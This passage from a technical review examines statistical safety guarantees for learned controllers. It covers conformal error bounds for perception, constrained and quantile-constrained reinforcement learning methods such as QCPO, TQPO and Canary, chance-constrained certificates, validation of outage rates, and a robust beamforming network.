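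With probability at least $1-\delta$, the set contains the true state, and any permitted action then has a risk of at most $\lambda$. This guarantee is local, because the calculation of $\sigma$ assumes perfect perception from the next step onwards. The calibration images must also come from the same distribution as the images in shielded operation. Scarbro and colleagues calibrated on images from random positions, whereas a shielded aircraft probably spends more time near the centre line. They suggest repeatedly collecting new images with the shield on and recalibrating, but leave this for future work.

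The $1-\delta$ probability is also an average that includes images for which the shield permits no action. Suppose half of the images give large sets that always contain the true state but lead the shield to permit no action, while the other half give small sets that miss the true state 10% of the time. The overall miss rate is 5%, but it is 10% when the aircraft moves.

Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of failure over a whole run only for perfect perception. If the aircraft starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, its probability of failing within $n$ steps is at most $1-(1-\lambda)^n$. At $\lambda$ = 10%, the strictest value they tried, the bound for 30 steps is 96%, which is almost useless. Lowering this bound to 5% would require $\lambda$ = 0.17%, and a shield that strict would probably block far more actions.

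They tested the shield in simulation, using a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft and 5,500 images, 825 of them for calibration. They counted how often each true state led to each predicted set, then computed the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and finishing. The conformal shield generally made failure less likely than a shield that used only the network's single best guess. At 95% coverage, it also finished more runs. At 99% and 99.5%, the aircraft was very likely to get stuck and finished fewer runs. Some of the gain in safety came from getting stuck, since a run that has stopped can no longer fail. The computation draws a new predicted set at each step, so it doesn't account for errors that persist across steps, such as those from a smear on the lens.

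### From one image to a whole run

The chances that a set misses the true state add up over a run, just as per-step collision risks do. To guarantee with 95% probability that no set misses the true state during a run with 100 images, the union bound requires 99.95% at each step. This takes at least 1,999 calibration errors per step, and with exactly 1,999, $C$ is the largest of them.

Another difficulty is that the controller influences which images the network receives, so a low average error gives little protection. Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, show this with an unstable system. In a simple version, the deviation $x$ doubles at each step unless the controller corrects it:

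$$x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k.$$

The network is exactly right strictly between −1 and 1, except at 0.5, and it reports 0 both there and everywhere outside that range. Suppose the operator commands the controller to move $x$ to 0.5. When $x$ gets there, the network reports 0, so the controller makes no correction and $x$ becomes 1. The network keeps reporting 0, and $x$ grows to 2, 4, 8 and so on. The average error between −1 and 1 is zero, and calibration images from random positions in that range would almost never include 0.5.

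A calibrated error bound can become invalid once the controller uses it. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which engineers collect images with one controller, compute an error bound from them and then give the bound to the controller. The robot now takes different paths and sees obstacles from different angles, where the network's errors may be larger. The paper calls this "closed-loop distribution shift".

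If the controller will stay the same, engineers can calibrate on whole runs. They record the largest error in each calibration run and rank these maxima. One of the maxima then serves as a bound on all the errors in a new run, even if those errors depend on each other. Nineteen calibration runs are enough for a finite 95% bound.

### Calibrating whole environments

If a controller may change, the calibration of its perception errors shouldn't depend on the path it takes. Dixit and colleagues therefore use the worst error from any position in a room. Their four-legged robot has to cross a room without hitting chairs, and a pretrained network draws a box around each chair it detects. For each of 400 simulated rooms, they compute how much the boxes must grow to enclose every visible chair from all 2,000 sampled positions. They rank these 400 amounts and choose a margin that, with 99% confidence,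 is large enough in at least 85% of new rooms.

The margin came to 0.75 m on each side of a box, which would block many paths. But if the enlarged boxes enclose the chairs from every position, the overlap of the boxes from several positions also encloses them. The robot can therefore shrink the area it treats as occupied as it moves, without weakening the guarantee. The planner keeps the robot out of areas not yet found to be free and avoids any state from which a collision would be inevitable.

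In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot hit no chairs. For comparison, Dixit and colleagues calibrated on errors averaged over positions, which gave a margin of only 5 cm. With this margin, the robot mistook part of a chair for free space in 54% of rooms and hit a chair in 14%. With a different planner setting, these figures were 64% and 2%. Both collision rates are within the 15% limit, presumably because most of the misjudged chairs were not in the way. When a chair stood on the straight line to the goal, the collision rate with the 5 cm margin exceeded the limit.

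With the large margin, the robot reached its goal slightly less often. Extra training on some of the rooms can reduce this loss, but those rooms then can't serve for calibration:

| Rooms for training | Rooms for calibration | Margin | Collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 0.68 m | 0% | 89% |
| 200 | 200 | 0.64 m | 0% | 94% |
| 300 | 100 | 0.93 m | 0% | 76% |

With fewer calibration rooms, the same confidence requires a higher rank, which explains the large margin in the last row.

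Dixit and colleagues then tested the physical robot in 30 real rooms. It stayed safe in 90% of them with the large margin, but in only half with the small one. This is good evidence that the large margin helps, but it doesn't show that the robot met the 15% limit, because with three failures in 30 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 24% at 95% confidence. The guarantee also doesn't strictly apply to these rooms, because they contained four to eight chairs and the calibration rooms had one to five.

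The 15% is a share of rooms, so in a room where the margin is too small, the robot might hit the same chair on every trip. The method also requires the obstacles to stay still, so it would not cover people walking through a warehouse.

### Error bounds that depend on the state

If the network makes most of its errors in a few places, a single margin for all positions is wider than necessary elsewhere. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) lets the bound vary with the state. In one of its simulations, a one-tenth-scale racing car takes a corner using lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and most of the perception error occurs near the corner.

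They divide the track into regions and record the largest error in each region during each calibration run. Conformal prediction then gives a separate error bound for each region, with a miss probability of $\delta_i$ in region $i$. By the union bound, all errors in a run stay within their bounds with probability at least $1-\sum_i \delta_i$. A search algorithm chooses the region borders and divides a total miss probability of 5% among the nine regions. A union bound over time would have to divide the same 5% among 50 steps.

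Reachability analysis turns these bounds into a guarantee for the whole run. Starting from all permitted initial positions, a program computes a set that contains every state the car could reach after one step. It uses the car's equations of motion and its controller, and allows for any perception error within the bounds. It then repeats the calculation from each new set. If no set touches a wall, the car can hit one only when an error exceeds its bound, which happens in at most 5% of runs.

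Geng and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one whose error bounds depend on the time step. Their other test was a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. The table gives their results with the smallest reachable sets, for which lower figures mean a more precise guarantee:

| Test | Bounds depend on | Total size of sets | Test runs within bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
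| Hill | State, 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Hill | Time | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing | State, 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing | Time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

On the hill, the sets shrank by a fifth, but the calculation took five times as long. With only two regions, the sets were larger than with time-based bounds. In the racing test, the verified distance from the wall was only slightly larger, at 21 cm compared with 20 cm for time-based bounds. The method leaves the controller unchanged, so it doesn't worsen driving performance. However, it takes computing time, and overly large sets can make a safe controller look unsafe.

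The racing controller always steers fully left or fully right, and whenever both are possible, the program has to follow both branches. Geng and colleagues limit the number of branches by merging similar ones. With at most 25 branches per step, the calculation took 49 hours but guaranteed a distance of only 9 cm from the wall. With a limit of 100, it took 109 hours and guaranteed 21 cm, and higher limits didn't increase that distance.

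The guarantee holds only if the equations of motion are correct and the calibration runs use the same controller as deployment. In the hill test, Geng and colleagues trained the network on sharp images, then applied the same blur to the images in the calibration and test runs. They present this as a test under distribution shift, but the bounds already allowed for the blur, so the test provides no evidence about changes after calibration.

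### Worst-case bounds

An earlier approach has no failure probability at all. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, assume that the estimation error never exceeds a known bound $E$. A barrier function $h(x)$ is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. To keep the system inside, the controller limits how fast $h$ may fall, and the limit tightens near the edge. With an estimated state $\hat x$ and an action $u$, a simple form of their condition is

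$$\dot h(\hat x, u) + \kappa\, h(\hat x) \ge E\,(c_1 + c_2 \lVert u \rVert),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\kappa$ sets how fast the system may approach the edge. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ limit how much an error in the state can change the left side. With $E = 0$, this is the ordinary barrier condition.

Suppose the warehouse robot drives straight at a shelf, where $h$ is its distance from the shelf and $\kappa$ is 1 per second. At an estimated distance of 0.5 m, the ordinary condition allows a speed of 0.5 m/s. If the estimate may be off by up to 0.1 m, the robust condition allows only 0.4 m/s, which is safe even if the true distance is 0.4 m.

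Dean, Taylor and colleagues tested this on a simulated Segway that learned to estimate its position and tilt from camera images, using 800 training images. In one run of each from the same start, the Segway left the safe region with the ordinary condition and stayed inside with the robust one. The paper gives no failure rate. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, above the assumed bound of 0.2, so strictly the guarantee didn't apply. If $E$ is too large, there may be no action that meets the condition. Practical versions then allow violations at a high penalty, which also gives up the guarantee.

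If the bound holds everywhere, it covers every step of every run, even if the controller changes. But this approach relies on the strong assumptions that the same state always produces the same image and that each image corresponds to only one state. Two identical aisles or a person hidden behind a shelf would violate these assumptions. Conformal prediction needs neither assumption, because ambiguous images just lead to larger calibration errors. However, it needs the true state for every calibration image, which is easy to get in a simulator but harder in a real warehouse.

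Proving a worst-case bound also takes a lot of data. Dean and Recht prove one for systems with known linear dynamics by sampling the states densely. With $T$ samples, their bound on the loss of performance shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(p+4)}$, where $p$ is the number of state dimensions that affect the image. Halving the bound therefore takes $2^{p+4}$ times as many samples, which is 64 times as many for a position on a floor and 1,024 times as many for a drone's position and orientation. These samples all come from one scene. If someone rearranges the shelves in it, the same position produces a different image and the bound no longer applies. A margin calibrated over many rooms can still cover the new layout if those rooms were representative.

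## How is a controller trained to meet an outage limit?

Besides adding a safety margin to make a controller more careful, designers can build the outage limit into its training. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which a computer runs the controller many times, mostly in a simulator, and adjusts its parameters to increase a reward. For the warehouse robot, the reward might be the number of parcels delivered.

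Constrained reinforcement learning adds a limit on cost. The standard version maximises the average reward $V(\pi)$ of a controller $\pi$ while keeping its average cost at or below $d$, by solving

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_{\pi}\; V(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[J] - d\big).$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of cost. Training raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is above $d$ and lowers it while the average is below, so the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty in advance.

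This procedure controls the average but not the outage probability, which is why about a third of runs in Jung and colleagues' driving tasks were outages. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2024) reports the same kind of training on three similar tasks, where more than 30% of runs again exceeded the threshold.

### Why a percentile has no simple gradient

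Averages are popular because their gradients are easy to estimate. Let $\theta$ be the controller's parameters and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ the probability that it chooses action $a$ in state $s$. For any number $X$ computed from a run,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[X] = \mathbb{E}\Big[X \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over runs, so we can estimate it from a batch of runs without knowing the probabilities that govern the world. If $X$ is a sum over steps, we can also evaluate each action using only the terms that come after it, which removes a lot of noise from the estimate.

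A percentile is not the average of any fixed number computed from one run, because whether a cost lies above the 95th percentile depends on all the other runs. Let $F$ be the cumulative distribution of the cost and $f$ its density. Differentiating $F(q_\tau; \theta) = \tau$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, q_\tau = -\frac{\nabla_\theta F(q_\tau; \theta)}{f(q_\tau; \theta)}.$$

The denominator is the density of the cost exactly at the percentile, and a batch contains few runs from which to estimate it.

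The outage probability, unlike the percentile, is the mean of an indicator that equals 1 if a run's cost exceeds $d$ and 0 otherwise, so standard methods can limit it directly. But estimates of it are noisy. At an outage rate of 2%, a batch of 100 runs contains two outages on average, and the estimated rate has a relative standard error of 70%. The indicator also doesn't reward lowering a run's cost unless the cost crosses $d$.

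### An extra cost at every step

Quantile Constrained Policy Optimization (QCPO), the method of Jung and colleagues, puts $q_{1-\varepsilon}$ in place of the average cost in the formula with $\lambda$. It then rewrites the percentile as an approximate average. Let $q(s)$ be the percentile of the remaining cost from state $s$, and $f_s$ the density of that cost. If a step costs $c$ and leads to state $s'$, then, leaving out discounting,

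$$q(s) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,(c + q(s'))\,\big], \qquad w = \frac{f_{s'}(q(s) - c)}{f_s(q(s))}.$$

The weight $w$ is large for steps after which the run is likely to end with a total cost right at the percentile.

Suppose the robot picks one of two aisles with equal probability. The 90th percentile of the cost is 20 in the left aisle and 12 in the right. Between those values, the density is 0.03 per unit of cost in the left aisle and 0.01 in the right, so the overall density is 0.02. Dividing each aisle's density by the overall density gives weights of 1.5 and 0.5. Multiplying these by the probability of each aisle gives an overall 90th percentile of $0.75 \times 20 + 0.25 \times 12 = 18$. In the left aisle, 16% of runs have a cost above 18, and in the right aisle 4% do, which averages to 10% as required. A plain average of 20 and 12 would give 16.

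QCPO raises the average from 16 to 18 by adding $(w-1)(c + q(s'))$ to the cost of each step. In the example, this extra cost is 10 for the left aisle and −6 for the right, which changes their costs from 20 and 12 to 30 and 6. With these extra costs, the ordinary gradient for averages applies. QCPO computes the extra costs from the current controller and holds them fixed during an update. It keeps each update small because they would be wrong for a very different controller.

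To get the densities, a neural network estimates several percentiles of the remaining cost in each state. QCPO then fits a Weibull curve to the four highest:

$$P(J > x) = e^{-(x/\beta)^{\alpha}}.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ determines how quickly the tail decays, and QCPO learns it separately for each state. A Gaussian distribution would fix that rate in advance.

QCPO kept the outage rate close to limits of 10% and 20% in the three driving tasks from the first section and a similar fourth task, all with $d = 15$. In two of these tasks, it also met limits of 5% and 2%, although it seemed to need more training to do so.

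Jung and colleagues prove that, for a fixed $\lambda$, an update improves the combined objective if the estimated gain is larger than certain error terms. This does not prove that the final controller meets the limit. The proof assumes that an action always has the same result in a given state and that the cost has a smooth distribution. Three of the four tasks violate both assumptions, because new goals appear at random and the cost counts the steps on which the robot touches an object, so its distribution has jumps.

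### Sampled gradients and the tilted multiplier

Li and colleagues avoid estimating the density. Because the density is always positive, $-\nabla_\theta F(q_\tau; \theta)$ points in the same direction as the percentile's gradient and differs only in length. Their method, Tilted Quantile Policy Optimization (TQPO), estimates this direction from sampled runs. In effect, it adds a penalty of $\lambda$ to each run whose cost is above the current percentile. (The paper's formulas instead penalise runs at or below the percentile, which is probably a misprint, since that would raise costs.) After each batch, TQPO moves its percentile estimate part of the way towards the value measured in that batch.

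The "tilt" changes how fast $\lambda$ moves. The standard update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{\lambda + \eta\,(q_{1-\varepsilon} - d),\; 0\},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose $d = 15$ and an untrained controller has a percentile of 75. Each update then raises $\lambda$ by $60\eta$. Later, even a controller that never incurs any cost lowers it by only $15\eta$ per update, so undoing ten early increases takes at least forty updates. Meanwhile the price of cost is too high and the controller is too cautious.

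TQPO uses a different step size for each direction:

$$\eta_{+} = \frac{G + \kappa}{1 + \kappa} \;\text{ if } q_{1-\varepsilon} \ge d, \qquad \eta_{-} = \frac{1 - G + \kappa}{1 + \kappa} \;\text{ if } q_{1-\varepsilon} < d.$$

Here $G$ is the estimated share of the percentile's values that lie at or below $d$, and $\kappa$ is a small constant. Early in training, $G$ is near zero, so with $\kappa = 0.1$ the step size is 0.09 for increases and 1 for decreases. As more of the percentile estimates fall below $d$, the two step sizes approach each other.

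Li and colleagues compared TQPO with QCPO at $d = 15$, repeating each training five times:

| Task | Limit | QCPO outages | QCPO reward | TQPO outages | TQPO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals in fixed places | 10% | 8% | 8.6 | 11% | 16.1 |
| Goals in fixed places | 5% | 3% | 2.1 | 5% | 14.2 |
| Goals in random places | 10% | 9% | 10.0 | 10% | 14.4 |
| Goals in random places | 5% | 3% | 3.5 | 6% | 12.5 |
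| Moving obstacles | 10% | 8% | 0.33 | 10% | 0.77 |
| Moving obstacles | 5% | 6% | −1.43 | 7% | −0.66 |

TQPO earned more reward in all six cases, sometimes several times as much. However, its outage rate exceeded the limit by one or two percentage points in three of them, so the claim that it "fully meets safety requirements" is too strong. The standard deviation between repeats was one point. QCPO exceeded the limit in one case and stayed below it in the others.

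Further tests separated the effects of the sampled gradient and the tilt. With goals in fixed places and a 5% limit, TQPO without the tilt earned 10.3, so most of the improvement over QCPO's 2.1 came from the sampled gradient. With goals in random places, it earned only 5.3, and most of the improvement came from the tilt. Constant step sizes of 0.2 for increases and 0.8 for decreases gave outage rates of 8% in both tasks, presumably because $\lambda$ settled too low.

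Li and colleagues also prove that the method converges to the best controller that meets the limit. But they assume that the combined objective is strictly concave in the controller's parameters (it has a single peak), which is generally false for neural networks. They also use a simpler loss function in the proof than in the experiments. The proof is therefore weak evidence about the networks they trained.

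### CVaR constraints in practice

In experiments, controllers trained with a CVaR constraint often have more outages than the limit allows, even though the constraint is stricter than the limit. This happens because training limits an estimate of the CVaR, and the estimate can be too low. With an accurate estimate, the stricter constraint should lead to fewer outages than allowed and less reward.

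Jung and colleagues tested a method that computes the CVaR as if costs followed a Gaussian distribution. It exceeded the outage limit in three of four tasks. When they replaced the Gaussian tail with a Weibull tail in one of those three, the method met the limit. In the remaining task, the Gaussian version and QCPO both met the limit, and QCPO earned more reward, as the theory predicts.

Estimating the CVaR without assuming a distribution again suffers from scarce data. At a 2% limit, the estimate depends on the worst 2% of runs, which is two runs in a batch of 100.

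### A margin from the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, replace the outage probability with a condition on the mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost, which every run helps to estimate. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance. For a threshold above the mean,

$$P(J \ge d) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (d - m)^2}.$$

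Requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\varepsilon$ and solving for $d$ gives

$$m + \sigma \sqrt{\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1} \;\le\; d.$$

The mean must therefore lie a certain number of standard deviations below the threshold. A Gaussian cost would need a much smaller margin:

| Outage limit | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin by Cantelli's inequality | 3 | 4.36 | 7 | 9.95 |
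| Margin for a Gaussian cost | 1.28 | 1.645 | 2.05 | 2.33 |

No smaller margin works for every distribution. If a run's cost is 20 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 4.36, so 20 is 4.36 standard deviations above the mean.

The margin is too large for most distributions. The robot in the first section's table has a mean cost of 0.38 objects and a standard deviation of 1.16. At a 5% limit, the Cantelli condition requires a threshold of at least 5.5, the CVaR constraint requires 4, and the outage limit itself requires only 2. This order holds for any cost distribution, because any controller that satisfies the Cantelli condition also satisfies the CVaR constraint.

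Tangri and Calliess accept this loss of reward in return for steadier estimates. They show that as the outage limit approaches zero, the relative variance of the indicator and CVaR estimates grows without bound, while that of the Cantelli estimate depends on the share of runs with a nonzero cost. The Cantelli estimate loses this advantage if only the failed runs have a cost, as in a task that either succeeds or fails.

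The variance needs one more step, because the square of a total cost is not a sum of separate costs per step. Without discounting, though,

$$J^2 = \sum_t \big(c_t^2 + 2\,y_t\,c_t\big),$$

where $y_t$ is the cost accumulated before step $t$. If two steps cost 1 and 2, the terms are 1 and $4 + 4$, which add up to $3^2$. Tangri and Calliess therefore add $y_t$ to the state. Each update of their method, Canary, looks for the highest estimated reward among nearby controllers that satisfy the Cantelli condition. If there are none, it first brings the mean below the threshold and then reduces the violation of the condition.

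They tested Canary at a 2% limit on three simulated tasks and repeated each training 30 times. A walking robot had a limited battery, a wheeled robot had to avoid hazardous areas, and an agent had to cross a small frozen lake without stepping on icy tiles. Two of the alternatives limited the indicator and the CVaR. The table shows the outage rate over the second half of training, followed by the reward:

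| Task | Canary | Indicator | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.2%; 81 | 3.0%; 203 | 3.8%; 123 |
| Hazards | 1.1%; 4.0 | 6.0%; 12.1 | 1.5%; 6.4 |
| Ice | 1.6%; 0.67 | 4.1%; 0.96 | 2.0%; 0.93 |

Another CVaR method did worse, with an outage rate of 35% on the ice. Canary was the only method whose average was below 2% in all three tasks, although four of its 30 repeats exceeded 2% on the hazards and another four on the ice. It also earned the least reward in every row of the table. With the battery, the indicator method exceeded the limit by one percentage point and earned two and a half times as much reward as Canary. Training the indicator method towards a 1% limit might have met the real limit with a smaller loss of reward than Canary's, but every constrained method in this comparison had the same 2% target.

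Canary never met its own safety condition in the battery and hazard tasks. The condition requires the mean cost to be at least 7 standard deviations below the threshold, but the distance was typically 6.1 in the battery task and 5.0 in the hazard task. At those distances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the outage rates are at most 2.6% and 3.8%. The measured rates were well below these bounds because the inequality is loose for these costs. A Gaussian tail would have predicted about one outage in a billion battery runs, which is two million times too low.

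The theory bounds how far one update can violate the Cantelli condition. The bound does not account for estimation errors, and it grows without limit as the discount factor for costs approaches 1. The experiments used undiscounted costs, so the bound does not apply to them.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, keep the outage probability itself and make it suitable for dynamic programming. They treat $d$ as a budget, subtract the cost of each step, and give the controller the remaining budget $b$ along with the state. Let $p(s, b, t)$ be the probability that a run in state $s$ at step $t$ will overspend. If the controller takes action $a$, then, again leaving out discounting,

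$$p(s, b, t) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\; p\big(s',\, b - c(s,a),\, t+1\big).$$

The value is 1 once the budget is negative, and 0 if the run ends before that happens.

Suppose the warehouse robot has two corners left on a trip and a 10% chance of hitting something at each. The probability that it exceeds its limit is 1% if it is allowed one more hit and 19% if it is allowed none. A good controller would keep its speed in the first case and slow down in the second. A controller without access to the number of hits still allowed has to act the same way in both cases, even if it observes the whole warehouse.

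The learner does not know the probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, so it samples next states for every combination of state and action and builds an ambiguity set around each measured distribution. It then runs the recursion with the worst probabilities in each set. The result, which Lu and Yi call a Bellman distributional certificate, is an upper bound on the outage probability. The algorithm chooses the controller with the highest estimated reward among those whose bound is below the limit by a small safety margin. If no controller qualifies, it returns "unresolved".

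With high probability, all the ambiguity sets contain the true probabilities at once. When they do, the bound holds for every controller, including one chosen after looking at the data, so it needs no correction for choosing the best of many. In the earlier *On the Optimal Deterministic Policy Learning in Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Yi, Lu and Wu simulated each candidate separately, and their guarantee required a number of samples that grew with the square of the number of states. In the new guarantee, the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of states, and Lu and Yi prove that this can hardly be improved. Halving the safety margin requires up to four times as many samples.

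These guarantees are the strongest of the four methods, but they apply to the smallest problems. The number of states must be finite, each action may lead to only a few next states, and the theory assumes a planner that can find the best certified controller. Lu and Yi do not claim that such a planner would be fast.

One test used an artificial problem with an outage limit of 13% and eight decisions, each between a safe and a risky action. It has 256 possible controllers, few enough to check them all. With 500 or 1,000 samples per state and action, the algorithm always returned "unresolved". With 2,000 samples it returned a controller in 30 of 150 trials, and with 5,000 or more it always did. Every controller it returned met the limit. With eight million samples, the average reward was 4.400, against 4.404 for the best possible choice.

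A comparison method limited the average cost to $\varepsilon d$, which guarantees the outage limit by Markov's inequality. It earned 3.91, 11% less than the best choice. The loss depends on the task. In a simulation of a battery on a power network, where line overloads were allowed to exceed a threshold in at most 15% of runs, the average-cost method earned only 0.2% less.

Lu and Yi also give an algorithm for problems where a table of states is impractical. It learns from sampled runs, using the indicator and the remaining budget. They prove only that training reaches a point where small changes bring little improvement. The safety guarantee comes from a separate test after training.

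The published results are not enough to rank all four methods, because Tangri and Calliess did not compare Canary with QCPO or TQPO, and the tasks and limits differ. For a neural network with a limit of 5 or 10%, TQPO seems the best choice if its target is somewhat stricter than the real limit. Canary makes more sense for limits of 2% or less when most runs have some cost.

### Controllers that see only part of the state

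All four theories assume that the controller observes the full state, but Jung and colleagues' experiments did not meet this assumption. Their robot received readings from motion sensors and lidar, and its network had a memory that combined these with earlier readings, actions, rewards and costs.

For a gradient estimated from whole runs, replacing the state with the history $h_t$ of observations and actions changes very little. The probability of a run is a product of three kinds of factor:

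$$\prod_t P(o_t \mid s_t)\; \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Only the middle factor depends on the controller's parameters, so the other factors drop out of the gradient of the logarithm. The formula for $\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[X]$ therefore remains correct when $h_t$ replaces the unobserved state $s_t$. This applies to TQPO's sampled gradient and to Canary's mean and variance, although for Canary the networks that estimate future costs during training would also need the history as input.

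QCPO loses more of its guarantee when the state is hidden, because its proof requires each action to have a predictable result. Even in a world without randomness, a robot that does not know which state it is in usually cannot predict its next observation.

The table of certificates becomes impractical because it would need a row for every history or belief. With two actions and ten possible observations, there are about $10^{13}$ histories after ten steps.

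The cost can be hidden too, since a real robot may not detect every collision that a simulator would record. If it misses some, a controller that takes its past costs or remaining budget as an input gets wrong values. The designer can add a bump sensor or train the controller without that input.

### Training runs and fresh runs

An outage rate measured during training applies to a controller that is still changing. Jung and colleagues plot the rate over the latest 100 training runs, which may come from several successive versions of a controller. Even if a single version produced all of them, ten outages in 100 runs would be compatible with a true rate of 16%. Tangri and Calliess report rates averaged over half of each training and over 30 repeats. These averages are good evidence about a training method, but an operator deploys one controller, which could be one of the four in 30 that exceeded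 the limit.

Picking the luckiest of several controllers is a bigger problem in training than in testing, because training produces so many versions. If a team saves 1,000 versions, each with a true outage rate of 10%, and measures each on its own 100 runs, there is an 86% chance that at least one will have two or fewer outages in its runs. If training reuses a limited set of warehouse layouts, the network can also learn those layouts in detail and do worse in others.

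Lu and Yi therefore separate training from validation. In the artificial problem with the 13% limit, they trained a controller on 168 million runs, picked one version at random and tested it on 602,267 new runs. The measured outage rate was 12.62%. Adding a margin of 0.175 percentage points gave 12.79%, which was below the limit, so they accepted the controller. They could solve this small problem exactly, so they also knew the true rate was 12.60%. An exact binomial test would probably have needed only about an eighth as many test runs.

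They had trained the controller towards a limit of 12.3% instead of 13%, and a gap like this is necessary. The multiplier pulls the outage rate towards the training limit, because the controller could use any spare allowance to earn more reward. But a controller whose outage rate is exactly at the required limit has at most a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. A team that needs to show with a few hundred runs that its controller meets a 5% limit should therefore train towards perhaps 1 or 2%. Training towards a lower limit reduces the reward. When Li and colleagues tightened TQPO's limit from 10% to 5%, the reward fell from 16.1 to 14.2 with goals in fixed places, and from 0.77 to −0.66 with moving obstacles.

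## How does a radio transmitter meet an outage limit with imperfect channel measurements?

A mobile base station sends signals to several phones at once without knowing exactly how those signals will travel. Schynol and Pesavento (2026), in *Hybrid Downlink Beamforming with Outage Constraints under Imperfect CSI*, trained a neural network to do this within an outage limit. CSI, or channel state information, is the station's knowledge of how signals travel. Each run is a single decision, so risk doesn't build up from step to step as it does for a robot.

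### How measurement errors cause outages

A station with several antennas can send the same signal from all of them, adjusting its strength and timing at each antenna so that the copies add up at one phone and cancel at another. This is called beamforming. A user's channel is a list of numbers, one per antenna, which describe how strongly and with what delay a signal from that antenna arrives. Reception depends on the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR), the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of everything else the user receives:

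$$\mathrm{SINR}_i = \frac{p_i\, S_{ii}}{\sum_{j \ne i} p_j\, S_{ij} + 1}.$$

Here $p_j$ is the power of the beam meant for user $j$, $S_{ij}$ is the power that user $i$ receives per unit of power in that beam, and the noise power is 1.

Suppose a station has two antennas and measures the channels of users A and B as (1, 1) and (1, −1). If both antennas send A's signal with equal strength, the copies add up at A and cancel at B. For B's signal, the station inverts the copy from the second antenna, so the copies cancel at A and add up at B. Each beam then delivers twice its power to its own user and nothing to the other, so a target ratio of 10 requires a power of 5 per beam.

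If the true channels are (1, 0.8) and (1, −0.8), each user receives 8.1 of the wanted signal and 0.1 of the other one. The ratio is 8.1/1.1, or 7.4, so both users miss the target. Raising the power to about 7 per beam would reach it. But if the true channels are (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), raising both beams to any equal power can't reach the target, because the interference grows along with the signal and the ratio stays below 9. Raising only one user's power lowers the other's ratio.

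A station measures a channel by comparing a known signal, called a pilot, with the copy it receives. Noise also distorts that copy, so measurement errors are unavoidable. In Schynol and Pesavento's simulations, the pilot power ranges from 10 to about 250 times the noise power. For a single antenna with an average channel power of 1, the average error power is 9% of the channel power with the weakest pilot and 0.4% with the strongest. In some systems, the phone measures the channel and sends back a compressed report, which adds rounding errors.

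The controller must minimize average power while each user misses the target ratio in at most 10% of cases. The targets vary between about 3 and 32. The 10% limit applies to each user separately, so with three users, between 10% and 30% of transmissions could miss the target for at least one user.

### A network that corrects the measurement

When the channels are known exactly, established algorithms can find good beams. Schynol and Pesavento keep one of these algorithms and train a network only to correct the channels that the algorithm uses. For each user, the network receives the strength of the measured channel, the target ratio, the power limit and an indicator of measurement quality, such as the pilot power. It also receives the similarity between the users' measured channels, since similar channels make the users' signals harder to separate.

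The network returns four positive numbers per user, $z_1$ to $z_4$, and the algorithm chooses beams as if the ratio were

$$\widehat{\mathrm{SINR}}_i = \frac{p_i\,(z_1 \hat S_{ii} + z_2\, g_i)}{\sum_{j \ne i} p_j\,(z_3 \hat S_{ij} + z_4\, g_i) + 1},$$

where $\hat S_{ij}$ is the value of $S_{ij}$ according to the measurement and $g_i$ is the measured channel's average power per antenna. A low $z_1$ means that less of the wanted signal may arrive than the measurement suggests. A positive $z_4$ allows for some interference from every other beam, even one that should cancel completely. In the two-antenna example, $z_1 = 0.81$ and $z_4 = 0.02$, with $z_2$ close to zero, would give exactly the true ratio for the channels (1, 0.8) and (1, −0.8), and the algorithm would choose the required power of about 7.

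The network can estimate only how large the errors usually are at a given measurement quality, not the error in a particular measurement. Training adjusts the allowance for error until it is too small in about 10% of cases.

The transmitter is a "hybrid", meaning it has fewer signal-processing chains than antennas. Most tests used five chains for 16 antennas. The transmitter picks five beam patterns from a fixed list of 16 and combines them digitally. The algorithm replaces one pattern at a time with the one on the list that gives the lowest total power.

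Training requires computing how a change in the four numbers affects the final beams. Schynol and Pesavento compute this by differentiating the equations that the best digital beams must satisfy, which avoids working back through every step of the algorithm. For three users, this means solving 30 linear equations instead of the 78 in a more direct version.

### Two ways to penalise outages

A multiplier raises the penalty while outages exceed the limit, as in the reinforcement-learning methods of the previous section. Here, however, the SINR formula is known, so training can directly calculate how a small change in the network would affect each user's reception.

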